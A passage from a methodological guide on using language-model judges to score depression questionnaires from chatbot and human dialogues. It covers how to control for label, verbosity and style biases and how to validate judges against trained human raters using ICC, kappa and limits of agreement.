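Neither team's system fully separates scoring from interviewing, because the judge scores the conversation after every turn and influences the next question. In Gong and Guecha's version, a symptom gets higher priority if the judge has rated it severe or if its rating is uncertain. A judge that rates symptoms as more severe would therefore lead to different questions, so swapping the judge would also change the transcript. In a comparison between speakers, the judge should score only finished interviews.

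### Ask about every item in a fixed number of turns

Gong and Guecha's interviews lasted at most 18 turns. They could end earlier if the judge was confident about every symptom, the total score had barely changed for three turns, or the conversation had covered 70% of the items. Under the 70% rule, an interview could leave out seven of the 21 BDI-II items, and those seven are worth up to 21 points.

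Such rules save time in screening, but they make the length of an interview depend on the speaker and the judge. They also make the scores on some items depend on what the speaker happens to mention. Gong and Guecha prepared no questions about suicidal thoughts or sex, and their judge could give points for these only if the speaker brought them up. A speaker who says more has more opportunities to do so.

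A fixed script removes these differences. The interviewer asks every speaker about every item in the same order, with one standard follow-up about how often the problem occurs and how bad it is. The eRisk rules prevented teams from asking about depression directly, but a team testing its own chatbots can do so. But a chatbot may agree that it has symptoms it would never have mentioned unprompted, so the score describes its answers to direct questions rather than its ordinary conversation.

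There is little evidence that full coverage makes totals more accurate. SINAI's system averaged only 6.5 messages per run but had the smallest error in 2025. The reason to use a script is to give both speakers the same chance to report each symptom. They may still write different amounts, so the team should record the word counts.

### Hide model names

The name of the model credited with a text can change the score a judge model gives it. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), models including Claude and Gemini scored texts that were labeled, truly or falsely, with the name of the model that wrote them. The Claude label raised scores regardless of which model had written the text, and the Gemini label lowered them. Claude scored its own texts 28 points lower when they were labeled as Gemini's.

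A label can affect scores even if it doesn't name a model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models gave higher scores to work labelled "self" and lower scores to work labelled "other", whatever its real source. Filenames can have an effect too. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found a small general preference for texts attributed to people over texts attributed to language models, and often larger effects that depended on the context.

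These judges rated quality, so the effect on a depression score is unknown, but hiding names is easy enough to be worth doing anyway. A program can replace them with one neutral label, such as "Speaker", in the transcript, the filename and any sentence where a chatbot introduces itself. Every transcript needs the same label, because *Same Text, Different Filename* found that texts without an informative label often scored lowest.

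Removing speakers' names from a dialogue leaves their writing style visible to the judge. The judges in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues favoured their own answers even without names. Self-preference disappeared when Chae and colleagues hid the source, but their judges assessed sets of story constraints selected from a shared pool, which carried no writing style. Style may therefore explain the self-preference that remains when names are hidden. The safest choice is a judge from a different model family than any of the speakers. Ansari and colleagues took a similar precaution with their simulated patients, running them on a model from Mistral, a family they were not evaluating.

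The interviewer's questions can also reveal information. Lin had judges score only the interviewer's side of each conversation, and they still ranked participants slightly better than chance (median AUC 0.59). Interviewers probably ask different follow-up questions when someone reports a problem. Showing the judge only the speaker's words would remove this clue, but an answer such as "yes, most days" makes no sense without the question. A fixed script mostly solves the problem because every speaker gets the same questions.

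### Score one item at a time

*LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues) compared two ways of getting a total score from real interviews. The data cover 541 sessions with 277 psychiatric inpatients, in which trained raters administered the MADRS and produced 5,804 ratings. Each of 25 open models read the whole transcript and gave a direct total from 0 to 60. For an item-based total, the model scored the ten items in separate requests and a program added the scores. The table shows the average error for some of the models.

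| Model | Direct total | Sum of items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 21.1 | 4.0 |

The paper's abstract says that summing items helped most models, but in its results table the sum had the smaller error for all 25 models. One reason is that errors on separate items partly cancel. Qwen 2.5 72B was off by an average of 0.74 points per item. If every error went in the same direction, its totals would have been off by 7.4 points, but they were off by only 3.8.

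Each item request contained the item's definition and only the relevant part of the interview, while a request for the total contained the full transcript and an overview of the scale. Some of the improvement may therefore come from shorter texts and better instructions. Kebe and colleagues also counted each unusable total as an error of 60 points and each unusable item score as an error of 6. QwQ failed to give a usable total for about 35 of the 541 sessions, which adds nearly 4 points to its average error but doesn't explain most of the 17-point gap.

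Lin's results are less favourable to item scoring. Summed item scores and direct totals ranked participants equally well (median AUC 0.78 for both), but the sums overrated severity relative to direct totals in 8 of 11 models. The interviews may explain the difference. Lin's interviewer did not have to ask about every item, as a MADRS interviewer does, so the judges had to guess more often. A small guess on each of eight items can add several points to the total. Item-by-item scoring is therefore safest when the interview covers all the items.

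### Ask for a quotation

If the judge must quote the transcript for every score above 0, anyone can check what it relied on. A program can confirm that the quotation appears word for word in the speaker's turns, which catches quotations that are invented or taken from the interviewer's questions. Gong and Guecha's judge could also paraphrase, which is harder for a program to verify.

*EDA* (2026), which describes a system for analysing depression, has useful rules for collecting such evidence. The model must track who had the symptom, when it occurred and whether the speaker denied it. Each quotation must express the item it supports, so boredom with one activity doesn't automatically count as a loss of interest. The model also must not count the same evidence twice, which should help with speakers who repeat themselves.

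Gong and Guecha didn't test whether quotations made their scores more accurate. A judge that searches for quotable evidence may focus on the most dramatic sentence, and a long transcript is likely to contain more dramatic sentences. Scoring instructions can add to the problem. Gong and Guecha's prompt maps "all the time" and "constantly" to a score of 3, which makes scoring more consistent but raises the scores of speakers who habitually exaggerate.

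### Allow "not assessed"

SINAI's judge gave a 0 both to symptoms the speaker denied and to symptoms that never came up, so nobody can tell them apart. Gong and Guecha's judge also gave a 0 to unmentioned symptoms, but with a confidence of 0 and a note that the transcript didn't discuss them. A "not assessed" answer records the same information more simply. The program can still count it as 0 in the total and can also calculate the highest total that the transcript allows.

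Suppose chatbot A has 22 points from 15 assessed items and chatbot B has 14 points from nine. If each remaining item could score from 0 to 3, A's total lies between 22 and 40 and B's between 14 and 50. These limits are extreme, but they show that B's true total could be higher than A's. The team can also compare A and B on only the items that the judge assessed for both.

A judge might mark difficult items "not assessed" instead of scoring them. Kebe and colleagues discouraged this by giving missing answers the maximum error, which requires reference scores. Without reference scores, a team can compare how often different judges choose "not assessed" for the same transcripts. If one judge chooses it for three items and another for twelve, the prompt doesn't define the option clearly enough.

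### Add up the scores in code, repeat the runs and use several judges

Language models make mistakes when they add up scores, so a program should add up the item scores instead. This also applies to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Kebe and colleagues found that totals given directly by a model were less accurate than sums of its item scores, even when a reasoning model had added up the items in its intermediate steps.

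Repeating the judge on one transcript averages out only the judge's own random error. Repeating the interview also averages out differences in the questions and replies. With n interviews and k judge runs for each,

standard error = √(interview variance / n + judge variance / (n × k))

Suppose totals have a standard deviation of 6 points between interviews and 2 points between judge runs. Scoring ten interviews once each gives a standard error of 2.0 points. Scoring each of them five times reduces it only to 1.9. Using the same 50 judge runs to score 50 interviews once each reduces it to 0.9.

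The team should report the average and spread of all runs. Gong and Guecha first interviewed each persona 30 times and submitted the three runs with totals closest to the median, since the task allowed three. A later version gave more weight to runs that agreed with the others. This limits the influence of unusual runs but can't correct an error that most runs share.

Using several judge models helps more than using several prompts, at least in Lin's data. Averaging over five instructions raised the reliability of differences between participants from 0.37 to 0.42. Averaging over three answer formats raised it to 0.45, and averaging over three models raised it to 0.58.

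Agreement between judges can still be misleading. When Lin's configurations each selected the same number of participants, they disagreed with one another on 18% of participants and with the questionnaire on 24%, so they shared some errors. The results should therefore show each judge's scores as well as the average.

Lin also tested whether a judge's stability reveals its accuracy. Configurations whose scores changed little when the instruction changed tended to rank participants better (a correlation of 0.71 with AUC), so an unstable score is a warning sign. But a stable score doesn't prove accuracy. Choosing each model's most stable configuration beat a plain default (the questionnaire's own instruction, with digits as answers) for only 5 of 11 models in the repeat.

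### Comparing pairs instead of totals

A judge can also read two transcripts and pick the more depressed speaker, so a constant offset in its scores doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues had judges compare the 66 pairs of eRisk 2025 personas this way and let them answer "Neither" if the evidence was insufficient. The published percentages convert to the following counts.

| Judge | Pairs decided | Correct | Wrong, same severity band | Wrong, different bands |
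|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 47 | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 66 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemma 27B | 66 | 51 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 49 | 5 | 6 |

The published accuracies of 76% and 82% for the two Llama models exclude pairs the models left undecided. Across all 66 pairs, the models got 71% and 74% right.

Wang and colleagues note that the judges made about as many mistakes within severity bands as between them. But only 12 of the 66 pairs come from the same band, so the error rate is much higher within bands. DeepSeek was wrong in 4 of those 12 pairs and in 5 of the other 54. Gemma was wrong in 8 of the 12, no better than guessing. The judges could mostly tell mild from severe depression, but they could not reliably separate scores as close as 13 and 15.

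A pairwise verdict also contains less information than two totals. Personas with 5 and 40 points get the same verdict as personas with 5 and 6. The verdict doesn't show which symptoms differ or whether either speaker is above a cut-off. If neither chatbot shows symptoms, the judge may still pick one. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 66 for 12 transcripts to 19,900 for 200.

Pairwise verdicts may also be more sensitive to length than totals. Pairs are most useful for checking the direction of a difference. If chatbot A is more depressed according to the totals, a judge who sees each pair in both orders should also pick A's transcript clearly more than half the time.

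### Checking that an edit leaves the symptoms unchanged

To test for verbosity or style bias, a team can change a transcript's length or style while keeping its symptoms the same, then have the judge score both versions. If the edit adds, removes or softens a symptom, the test can't reliably separate bias from the effect of that change.

A checklist helps to prevent this. For each questionnaire item, one person records whether the speaker reports, denies or doesn't mention the symptom, along with the quotation, time, frequency and intensity. A second person fills in the same checklist for the edited version without seeing the original. If the checklists differ, the team corrects the edit or discards the pair. This takes human effort, but nobody has to rate how depressed the speaker is.

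When a dialogue is padded or compressed, a program can confirm that every symptom statement is still there word for word. A person still has to read the added or deleted text, since "I had a great time at the lake" is evidence against a loss of pleasure. Rewriting changes the statements themselves, so the checkers should also match each complaint to the closest answer on the questionnaire. Changing "unbearable" to "difficult" could lower the sadness score from 3 to 1 or 2.

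The judge under test shouldn't decide which edits to keep. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, had GPT-4o write wordier versions of 50 good answers and revise any that a GPT-4o judge scored below 9 out of 10. In the main test, the wordier versions lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 8.78. The drop might have been larger without the filter, which favoured versions the judge scored highly. The starting average of 9.12 also left little room for padding to raise the score.

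A depression score has the same problem at both ends of the scale, so the test set should include transcripts with mild, moderate and severe symptoms, and some with none, where false positives are easiest to see.

Simulated dialogues are another source of test material. *LongCounsel-8* (2026) sets the PHQ-8 item scores before a model writes each dialogue, and matches turn lengths to real counselling. A team could use the same method to generate a short and a long dialogue from the same item scores. The team would still need the checklist, because the longer dialogue may express the symptoms more fully.

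### Padding and compression

For the padding test, the team adds neutral sentences to the speaker's existing replies, for example about how a bus route works. The number of turns stays the same. The judge then scores the original and padded versions separately, in random order. The result is

points per 100 words = 100 × (padded total − original total) / words added

Suppose adding 1,000 words to each of 30 transcripts raises their average total score from 14.0 to 15.8, or 0.18 points per 100 words. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 3 points across transcripts, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.07 to 0.29 points per 100 words.

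The team can use this number to estimate how much verbosity bias matters for a particular comparison. If chatbot A writes 1,500 words more than chatbot B, a bias of 0.18 points per 100 words would produce a gap of 2.7 points (interval 1.0 to 4.4), which could explain part of an 8-point difference but not all of it. This assumes that each extra 100 words has the same effect, which the team can check by adding 500 words to one copy and 1,000 to another.

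The judge fails if the bias could produce a gap large enough to affect the conclusion. The team should set that limit before running the test, perhaps at a 1-point change in score over the actual difference in length between the dialogues being compared. An interval that includes both zero and 4 points is inconclusive, not a pass. Item scores help explain a failure. If an item rises and the judge quotes the padding as evidence, the judge has scored neutral text as a symptom. If items fall, the padding may have made the real complaints less prominent.

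The team also compresses the dialogues by deleting greetings, repetition and unrelated stories while keeping every symptom statement, then divides the change in the total by the number of words removed. This test uses the speaker's own extra words, which are more realistic than text about bus routes. If the score falls, the team should check which quotations have disappeared. These may be harmless remarks that the judge had misread, or real symptoms that the checklist missed.

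Ansari and colleagues shortened eight-turn medical consultations to two, four and six turns and found no clear change in self-preference. Cutting a depression interview short in this way would not isolate the effect of length, because it would remove symptoms along with words. A lower total score therefore wouldn't be evidence of bias.

Kebe and colleagues offer indirect evidence on the effect of length. Their models made slightly larger errors for patients with longer transcripts. The analysis used absolute errors, so it doesn't show whether those scores were too high or too low. Patients with long interviews may also be harder to rate.

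A judge that gives every transcript 14 points would pass the padding and compression tests. The team should therefore also add one clear symptom statement to some transcripts. The score on the matching item should rise, and the other item scores should barely change.

### Rewriting in another model's style

The test for style bias uses a model from an unrelated family to rewrite chatbot A's replies in chatbot B's style. The rewriter will also make changes unrelated to B's style, such as correcting typos or grammar, so a simple before-and-after comparison of scores includes their effect.

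*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem of the rewriter's side effects by rewriting the text twice. The rewriter first puts A's transcript into B's style, then puts the result back into A's style. The comparison uses only the two rewritten versions, because both contain the side effects. The method was developed for reward models, but it can be adapted to symptom scores.

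| Version of A's transcript | Average total |
|---|---|
| Original | 20.0 |
| Rewritten in B's style | 16.0 |
| Rewritten again in A's style | 17.5 |

In this invented example, comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an apparent style effect of 4 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives only 17.5 − 16.0 = 1.5 points. The other 2.5 points come from the rewriting itself. The team then repeats this with B's transcripts in the opposite direction and averages the results. The judge fails if the remaining style effect exceeds the preset limit. The versions should also be similar in length, or the result will mix style with verbosity.

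The correction assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions of rewriting, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the style. Both assumptions can fail with symptom scores. If each rewrite softens the complaints a little, the second version will be milder than the first and the side effects won't cancel. Scores also can't fall below 0, so effects are no longer additive near the bottom of the scale. The checklist and a range of severities are necessary here too.

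### Having every judge score every transcript

Editing tests examine one judge at a time. A crossed test compares judges by having each one score every transcript from every speaker. Suppose two judges give a verbose speaker and a terse speaker these average totals.

| | Verbose speaker | Terse speaker | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| Judge 2 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Speaker's average | 19.5 | 14.5 | 17 |

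The overall average is 17. Judge 1 averages 20 and judge 2 averages 14, so the judge effects are +3 and −3. The verbose speaker averages 19.5 and the terse speaker 14.5, so the speaker effects are +2.5 and −2.5.

If these were the only effects, judge 1 would give the verbose speaker 17 + 3 + 2.5 = 22.5 points. The actual score is 24, and the remaining 1.5 points are the interaction between judge and speaker. This interaction is +1.5 for judge 1 with the verbose speaker and for judge 2 with the terse one, and −1.5 for the other two combinations.

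The speaker gap is therefore 2 × (2.5 + 1.5) = 8 points under judge 1 and 2 × (2.5 − 1.5) = 2 points under judge 2. The judge effect cancels out of both gaps, but the interaction doesn't. A team that used only one judge would report a large or small difference between the speakers depending on which judge it used.

To see whether chance could explain the interaction, the team subtracts judge 2's score from judge 1's for each transcript. In the example, this difference averages 9 points for the verbose speaker and 3 for the terse one. With 25 transcripts per speaker and a standard deviation of 4 points, the 6-point gap between those averages has a 95% interval from about 3.7 to 8.3. The judges clearly disagree about how far apart the speakers are, so at least one judge has a differential bias.

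The test can't show which judge is right. Judge 1 may give extra points for length, or judge 2 may miss symptoms in long replies. Judge 2 may also use a narrower range of scores for everyone. The team can check this by comparing speakers who differ in severity but write the same amount. Even perfect agreement between the judges wouldn't rule out bias. If both added 3 points to every verbose transcript, the interaction would be zero, but the speaker gap would still be 3 points too large.

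The padding test can narrow down why the judges disagree. The team pads the terse speaker's transcripts to the verbose speaker's length and has both judges score them again. If judge 1's average rises by about 6 points and judge 2's stays the same, verbosity bias in judge 1 would explain the disagreement. If neither score changes, the judges probably score the content of the speakers' statements differently, and the team needs a reference score from outside the models to decide between the judges.

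## Comparing the judge with human raters

Only human raters can show how depressed a dialogue sounds to a trained person, so a team needs them to score some dialogues. Validation studies usually report how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. To compare two chatbots, a team also needs to know whether the judge makes the same error for both.

### Choosing a reference score

What agreement with a reference score means depends on where that score comes from.

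| Reference score | What close agreement shows | Works for a chatbot under test? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained raters score the same transcript | The judge reads the text much as trained people do | Yes |
| A clinician interviews the patient separately | The judge's score reflects the patient's condition | No |
| The patient's own questionnaire | The judge's score matches what the patient reports | No |
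| A persona's assigned total | The judge recovers the intended severity, if the persona portrays it well | No |

A team that compares chatbots therefore needs raters who read the transcripts. These raters also have the same evidence as the judge. If the wordier chatbot mentions more symptoms, the judge's and raters' totals should both rise, and the difference between them should stay the same. If the reference were a patient's own questionnaire, the extra disclosure would look like an error by the judge.

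Assigned totals don't have to be collected from raters, but they are less certain. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users at different levels of suicide risk, then asked clinicians how much risk each user conveyed. The clinicians' answer matched the level in the user's prompt in 149 of 208 ratings (72%). In 53 of the 59 mismatches, they saw less risk than the prompt specified. The simulated patients in *The Average Patient* instead overstated their symptoms, so assigned scores can be too high or too low.

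### Selecting dialogues and raters

The sample needs the same number of dialogues from each speaker model, and a mix of short and long ones from each. If all the long dialogues come from chatbot A and all the short ones from chatbot B, no analysis can separate the effect of length from other differences between the two. If a chatbot rarely writes short replies, the team can instruct it to write them for part of the sample.

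The dialogues should also cover the range of severity in which the team will use the judge. Jin and colleagues, whose chatbot asks about the seven items of a short BDI-II, didn't invite 12 people with severe depression because nobody had established that the chatbot was safe for them. That was sensible, but their results don't extend to the top of the scale.

Bentley and colleagues ended each conversation after 20 turns or 4,000 words to standardise clinicians' rating time. Such a limit excludes longer dialogues, where any effect of length is probably largest, so a team that is worried about length effects should be reluctant to set one.

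At least two trained raters should score each dialogue, using the same item definitions as the judge and the same rule for symptoms that never come up. Otherwise, the judge's offset may only reflect different instructions. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety test that the 90 conversations were meant to validate. It reports that breaking the scoring guide into single, narrow questions improved agreement among clinicians, and between clinicians and the judge.

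The raters should not know which model produced a dialogue or what scores the judge and the other rater gave it. They may still recognize a model by its writing style, so it's worth asking them afterwards to guess which model produced each dialogue. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, their expectations about a model may have influenced their scores.

The raters should also get the speakers' dialogues in mixed order. The clinicians in the suicide-risk study rated one chatbot's conversations at a time. If they had gradually become stricter, that alone would have made the later chatbots look worse. Bentley and colleagues checked agreement after each batch, and it fell only from 0.81 after the first to 0.77 over all three. However, this doesn't rule out the problem, because raters who all become stricter together still agree with one another.

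### Measuring agreement between the raters

Human agreement comes first because it limits how well any judge can do. Suppose the reliability of a single rater's totals is 0.70, meaning that 70% of their variance reflects real differences between dialogues. For the average of k raters with equally noisy scores, the reliability is

k × 0.70 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.70)

This gives 0.82 for two raters and 0.88 for three. A judge whose scores matched the true severity of every dialogue would still correlate at only √0.82 = 0.91 with the average of two such raters. If a team reports a correlation of 0.80 without the raters' reliability, readers can't tell whether the judge or the raters caused most of the disagreement.

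Experts can disagree a great deal. In *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), four psychologists rated 60 simulated therapy conversations. Agreement between pairs of psychologists, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.12 to 0.39. Tau is 1 when two people rank the conversations in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. One psychologist agreed little with the other three.

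The clinicians in the suicide-risk study did better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. But the most common disagreement between two clinicians was that one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". During practice, they were also less consistent when rating chatbots with longer replies that covered several points. A single overall figure could hide such a difference, so the team should calculate human agreement separately for each speaker and for short and long dialogues.

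The raters may also disagree about how the chatbots compare. If rater 1 scores chatbot A 6 points above chatbot B and rater 2 scores them equally, their average gap of 3 points is a poor standard for testing the judge. The team should then discuss some of the dialogues with the raters and clarify the scoring rules before continuing, preferably with new dialogues.

### What the usual statistics miss

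Imagine a judge that is exactly 5 points too high on every dialogue.

| | Dialogue 1 | Dialogue 2 | Dialogue 3 | Dialogue 4 | Dialogue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human total | 4 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 28 |
| Judge's total | 9 | 15 | 21 | 27 | 33 |

The correlation is 1.00, because adding a constant doesn't affect it.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) has two common versions that treat this offset differently:

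consistency = D / (D + E)

absolute agreement = D / (D + R + E)

D is the variance between dialogues, R is the variance between the raters' average levels, counting the judge as a rater, and E is the remaining variance. In the example, D = 90, R = 12.5 and E = 0, so consistency is 1.00 and absolute agreement is 90 / 102.5 = 0.88. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses both versions, with the usual labels of "moderate" from 0.50, "good" from 0.75 and "excellent" from 0.90, so the judge in the example has "good" absolute agreement even though it always scores 5 points too high.

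The ICC also depends on how much the dialogues vary in severity. If the human totals were 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16, D would be 10, and the same 5-point offset would lower absolute agreement to 10 / 22.5 = 0.44. Two teams could get very different ICCs for the same judge because one sampled a wider range of severity.

Weighted kappa compares categories, such as the severity bands, and counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one:

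weighted kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Weighted kappa commonly weights each disagreement by the square of the number of bands between the two ratings. With the usual BDI-II bands, the judge in the example puts dialogues 2, 3 and 5 one band too high. The average squared disagreement is 0.6, compared with 2.2 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.6 / 2.2 = 0.73, which looks respectable even though three of the five dialogues are in the wrong band. Kappa also ignores errors within a band. Scoring every 20 as a 28 would not lower kappa, because both totals are moderate. Like the ICC, kappa depends on the mix of dialogues.

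Limits of agreement are expressed in questionnaire points and therefore make an offset visible:

limits = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

About 95% of the differences between judge and human should lie between the two limits of agreement. In the example, both limits are 5. With an average difference of 4 and a standard deviation of 5, the limits would be −5.8 and 13.8, so the judge could be nearly 14 points too high on a single dialogue. For most purposes, the limits are more informative than the correlation, the ICC or weighted kappa. But in their standard form they combine all the dialogues, so they don't show whether the judge treats one speaker differently.

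### Testing whether the error depends on the speaker

Judge 1 from the crossed test gave the verbose speaker an average score of 24 and the terse speaker 16. Suppose trained raters score the same dialogues.

| | Verbose speaker | Terse speaker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Human raters | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Judge minus human | +4 | −1 | 5 |

The offset is +4 for one speaker and −1 for the other, so the differential bias is 5 points. The raters agree that the verbose speaker sounds more depressed, but the gap between the two speakers is more than twice as large in judge 1's scores.

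This would be hard to see in the usual statistics. With equal numbers of dialogues, the average offset is only 1.5 points. If the human totals have a standard deviation of 10, and the differences between judge and human totals have a standard deviation of 5 for each speaker, the correlation between judge and raters is still about 0.88.

A judge with a larger offset can still compare speakers more accurately. Judge 2 gave the same speakers 15 and 13, which are 5 and 4 points too low. Its differential bias is only −1, so it compares the speakers better than judge 1 does, although it estimates their severity less accurately.

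The number of dialogues depends on the smallest differential bias that the team wants to detect. For a 3-point difference, with a standard deviation of 5, a two-sided 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference,

dialogues per speaker = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 3² = 43.6

The team therefore needs about 44 dialogues from each speaker. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 98 per speaker, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 392. With 44 per speaker, the standard error of the differential bias is 5 × √(2/44) = 1.07, and the 95% interval for judge 1 is about 2.9 to 7.1, well above zero. Two raters would each have to score all 88 dialogues, which takes about 59 hours in total at 20 minutes per dialogue.

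A regression can then show what the error is related to:

judge total − human total = a + b × speaker + c × words + d × human total + random error

"Speaker" is 1 for the verbose speaker and 0 for the terse one, and "words" is the length of the speaker's side in hundreds of words. When "speaker" is the only predictor, its coefficient b is the differential bias, 5 points. The team then adds the other two predictors.

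Suppose c is 0.2 points per 100 words, and the verbose speaker writes 1,500 more words on average. Length then accounts for 15 × 0.2 = 3 of the 5 points, and b falls to 2, which may come from style or from how the judge reads certain complaints. This estimate works only if length varies within each speaker's dialogues. It is also only a correlation, so the padding test is better evidence that length itself causes the error.

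The regression includes the human total because a judge may exaggerate differences in severity. If it adds more points to severe dialogues than to mild ones, the more depressed speaker gets a larger offset even if the judge responds only to symptoms. A positive d, the coefficient on the human total, would show this.

Random error in the human scores distorts d. When a rater happens to score a dialogue 4 points too high, the human total rises by 4 and the judge's apparent error falls by 4. The two are then negatively related even if the judge is faultless. With a reliability of 0.80, this alone makes d about −0.2. Because the raters gave the verbose speaker 3 more points, the regression would overestimate b as 5.6 instead of 5.

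Because each dialogue has two raters, the team can avoid most of this problem. They subtract rater 1's total from the judge's and use rater 2's total as the predictor, then swap the raters and average the results. This keeps the same rater's random errors from appearing on both sides of the equation, provided the two raters don't tend to make the same mistakes.

### What validation studies have found

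Four recent validation studies compare judges with clinicians or other mental-health experts. Only Jin and colleagues' judge scored depression. The other three scored how well a chatbot responded to someone in distress, so their results apply to symptom scores only by analogy.

| Study | What the judge scored | Human reference | Main result | Errors by speaker model | Errors by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
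| Badawi and colleagues | Single replies, seven qualities from 1 to 5 | Three experts | Consistency ICC from 0.26 to 0.95 | Not reported directly | No |
| Pombal and colleagues | Therapy conversations, five criteria from 1 to 6 | Four psychologists | Tau of 0.38 with their average | No | No |
| Bentley and colleagues | Responses to suicide risk, in categories | Three clinicians per dialogue | Alpha of 0.81 with their consensus | Agreement only | No |
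| Jin and colleagues | Answers to seven BDI-II items | Psychiatrist's diagnosis | Kappa of 0.72 | Speakers were people | No |

None of the four compared the judge's errors on short and long dialogues.

Badawi and colleagues had the largest sample. For their dataset MentalAlign-70k, they took 1,000 requests for mental-health support, each with one human reply and nine from language models, and had four judge models and three experts rate all the replies. The experts didn't know who or what had written each reply. The paper gives no figure for how well the experts agreed with one another, so we can't compare that with how well the judges agreed with them.

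The judges' average scores were higher than the experts' in 26 of the 28 combinations of judge and quality. The largest difference was 0.82 points, for GPT-4o on empathy.

The ICCs in this study make the judges look more reliable than they are on single replies. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all 1,000 requests before calculating the ICC, which removes most of the random error. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings of guidance, the consistency ICC was 0.88, which is relevant to ranking models. The relevant figure for scoring a single dialogue is the judge's correlation with the experts on individual replies, which works out to about 0.60 from the published errors and standard deviations.

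The paper reports bias by judge and by quality, but not by the model that wrote the replies. Its average scores allow a rough calculation of the bias for each model.

| Model that wrote the replies | Experts' average | Four judges' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.76 | 4.89 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.54 | 4.74 | +0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.20 | 4.36 | +0.16 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 4.20 | 4.69 | +0.49 |
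| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.18 | 4.80 | +0.62 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 3.64 | 4.05 | +0.41 |

The experts rated Llama's replies 0.36 points higher than Haiku's, but the judges rated Haiku's slightly higher, so the judges' bias differed between the two models by enough to reverse their ranking.

GPT-4o's average could rise by at most 0.24 points before reaching the top of the scale, which explains part of the pattern. This limit doesn't explain Haiku's increase. The experts gave Haiku and Qwen 2.5 almost the same average, but the judges scored Haiku 0.62 higher than the experts did and Qwen only 0.16 higher. The paper's tables for individual judges show somewhat higher scores for Qwen 2.5, which would make its difference about 0.28, still less than half of Haiku's. Favouritism within the Claude family doesn't explain Haiku's increase either, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated its replies even higher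 than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Length or style could be responsible, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

Bentley and colleagues reported their results separately for each chatbot. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The other three judges showed a similar pattern, so GPT-4o's familiarity with its own text is probably not the main reason for the difference. There were only 30 conversations per chatbot, but the 95% intervals don't overlap (0.87 to 0.96 and 0.59 to 0.81).

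The lower agreement for Gemini 3 doesn't by itself show differential bias, because GPT-4o's errors may have been equally common in both directions. Across all three chatbots, GPT-4o was stricter than the consensus in 25 of 380 ratings and more lenient in another 25. The article gives these counts for each part of the scoring guide but not for each chatbot, so GPT-4o could have been too strict with one chatbot and too lenient with another.

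The judge's overall agreement of 0.81 with the consensus also isn't directly comparable to the 0.77 among clinicians, because a consensus of three people is less noisy than one person's rating and therefore easier to agree with. When Bentley and colleagues treated GPT-4o as a fourth rater, overall agreement was 0.76, nearly the same as without it. This comparison is fairer, and the result is still good for the judge. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and other clinicians might apply its guide less consistently.

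For their benchmark MindEval, Pombal and colleagues compared only rankings. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a tau between 0.16 and 0.42 with the individual psychologists, similar to the range among the psychologists. Adding a point to every score from the judge would not change these figures. Pombal and colleagues chose Claude partly because the distribution of its scores was closest to the human one, but that doesn't rule out a different offset for each chatbot.

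In a separate test of length, the chatbots were told to keep every turn under four sentences. The average score rose, although the best chatbot's score fell, which is some evidence that the judge doesn't simply prefer long replies. But the psychologists rated conversations from the original setup, so it is unclear whether they would have liked the shorter versions as much as the judge did. When GPT-5 replaced Claude as the judge, GPT-5's own conversations moved up by an average of 1.6 places out of 12, another sign that a judge can rank the chatbots well overall and still misplace one of them.

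Jin and colleagues tested 115 people, 28 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. At a cut-off of 3, which they chose because it worked best in this sample, the chatbot's score agreed with the psychiatrist's diagnosis for 102 of the 115. Kappa was 0.72 and would have been about 0.80 at the questionnaire's published cut-off of 4, so the choice of cut-off didn't inflate it. But a yes-or-no diagnosis can't show how many points too high or too low a score is.

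The same study collected data that could have answered this question. Another group of 67 students filled in the paper questionnaire and also talked to the chatbot, so each had two scores on the same seven items. But the article reports only which version they preferred.

### When the interview repeats the questionnaire

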